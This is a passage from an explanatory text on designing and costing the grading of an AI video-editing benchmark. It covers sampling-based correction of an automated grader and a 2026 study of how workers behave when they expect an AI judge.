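| Annotators at $20 an hour answer 20 items, editors answer 10 | 900 | $39,600 |
| Editors grade a random 10%, an automated grader does the rest | 72 | $5,760, plus the AI |

Programs are the best place to start, because they can check a video's running time repeatedly at almost no cost. They don't save much here, though, since someone still has to watch the video to grade the other 25 items. Programs save far more when they can score a whole task, as they do for 64 of the 100 tasks in AgenticVBench.

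Yes-or-no items save money less directly. Answering thirty of them may take longer than giving one overall score, but they can reduce disagreement between graders. If they cut the standard deviation between graders from 10 points to 5 in the ferry example, the best k falls from 2.4 to 1.2, and one grader is enough for most tasks. However, the project has to pay experts to write and test the items beforehand, and the grades may miss qualities that are hard to put into a checklist.

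Clear items also allow the project to use lower-paid graders. The annotators in the table earn a quarter of what the editors do, so the project would save money even with two people watching each video. It would first have to check that annotators give the same answers as editors on those 20 items.

Having people grade a sample saves the most. The project can use the sample both to test the automated grader and to correct its scores. Suppose the automated grader's average score for all the videos is 38%. On the random sample, its average is 40% and the editors' average is 33%. Its average there is seven points too high, so the corrected average for all the videos is 31%.

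This works well for the overall average but less well for ranking systems. A sample of 216 videos has only about 11 from each of the 20 systems. If the gap between the automated grader's scores and the editors' scores has a standard deviation of 15 points across videos, the correction has a standard error of about one point for the overall average but 4.6 points for a single system. A five-point bias towards one system could easily go unnoticed. The project could instead draw a larger sample from the few systems near the top, where the ranking matters most.

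Paying a second expert to grade when scores are close spends money where another opinion can change the result. If Theo's trailer scores 71 and the AI system's scores 73, a second editor could easily reverse the order, but this is very unlikely if the scores are 90 and 30.

But this design misses confident mistakes. An editor who overlooks the shot of the sale papers may give the trailer 95, and nobody will check it. The project should therefore add second grades for a small random sample of the other videos. It should also decide what counts as close before grading starts and apply the same rule to people and AI. Giving second chances only to human trailers that narrowly fail would raise the human score.

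### An experiment with AI grading at $11.67

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) show in *When an AI Judges Your Work* that the saving from AI grading can be very large. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures each. They told about half the workers that a graduate student would judge the captions and the rest that ChatGPT would. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a $1 bonus. Both kinds of judge then graded every caption for interest, effort and accuracy.

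ChatGPT graded all the captions for $11.67, plus a day of a co-author's time to write and run the program. Three graduate students averaged 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, or $40 an hour. If the co-author's day had also cost $40 an hour, AI grading would have cost about $332, roughly a twentieth of what the students cost. The gap would be wider if the graders were lawyers or doctors, who charge more.

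Workers who expected an AI judge pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for those who expected a person, which suggests that more of them used chatbots or other outside help. Their captions were longer, but they spent less time on each. Among captions of the same length, theirs were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on who or what graded them.

The choice of grader also changed which captions scored higher. ChatGPT gave the captions written for a human judge a higher average score than those written for ChatGPT, 6.32 against 6.05 out of 9. The graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, 5.07 against 4.97, apparently because they gave more credit for length. After Almog and colleagues adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the students gave higher scores to the captions written for a human judge.

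In an AI evaluation, this is mainly a risk for the human baseline. Editors who hear that an AI model will grade their trailers may take less care or get help from a chatbot, and either would distort the comparison with AI. Professionals with a reputation to protect may react less strongly than online workers writing captions. A project that uses the sampling design could truthfully tell its editors that a person may grade any of their trailers. However, Almog and colleagues didn't test whether a chance of human grading is enough to keep people careful.
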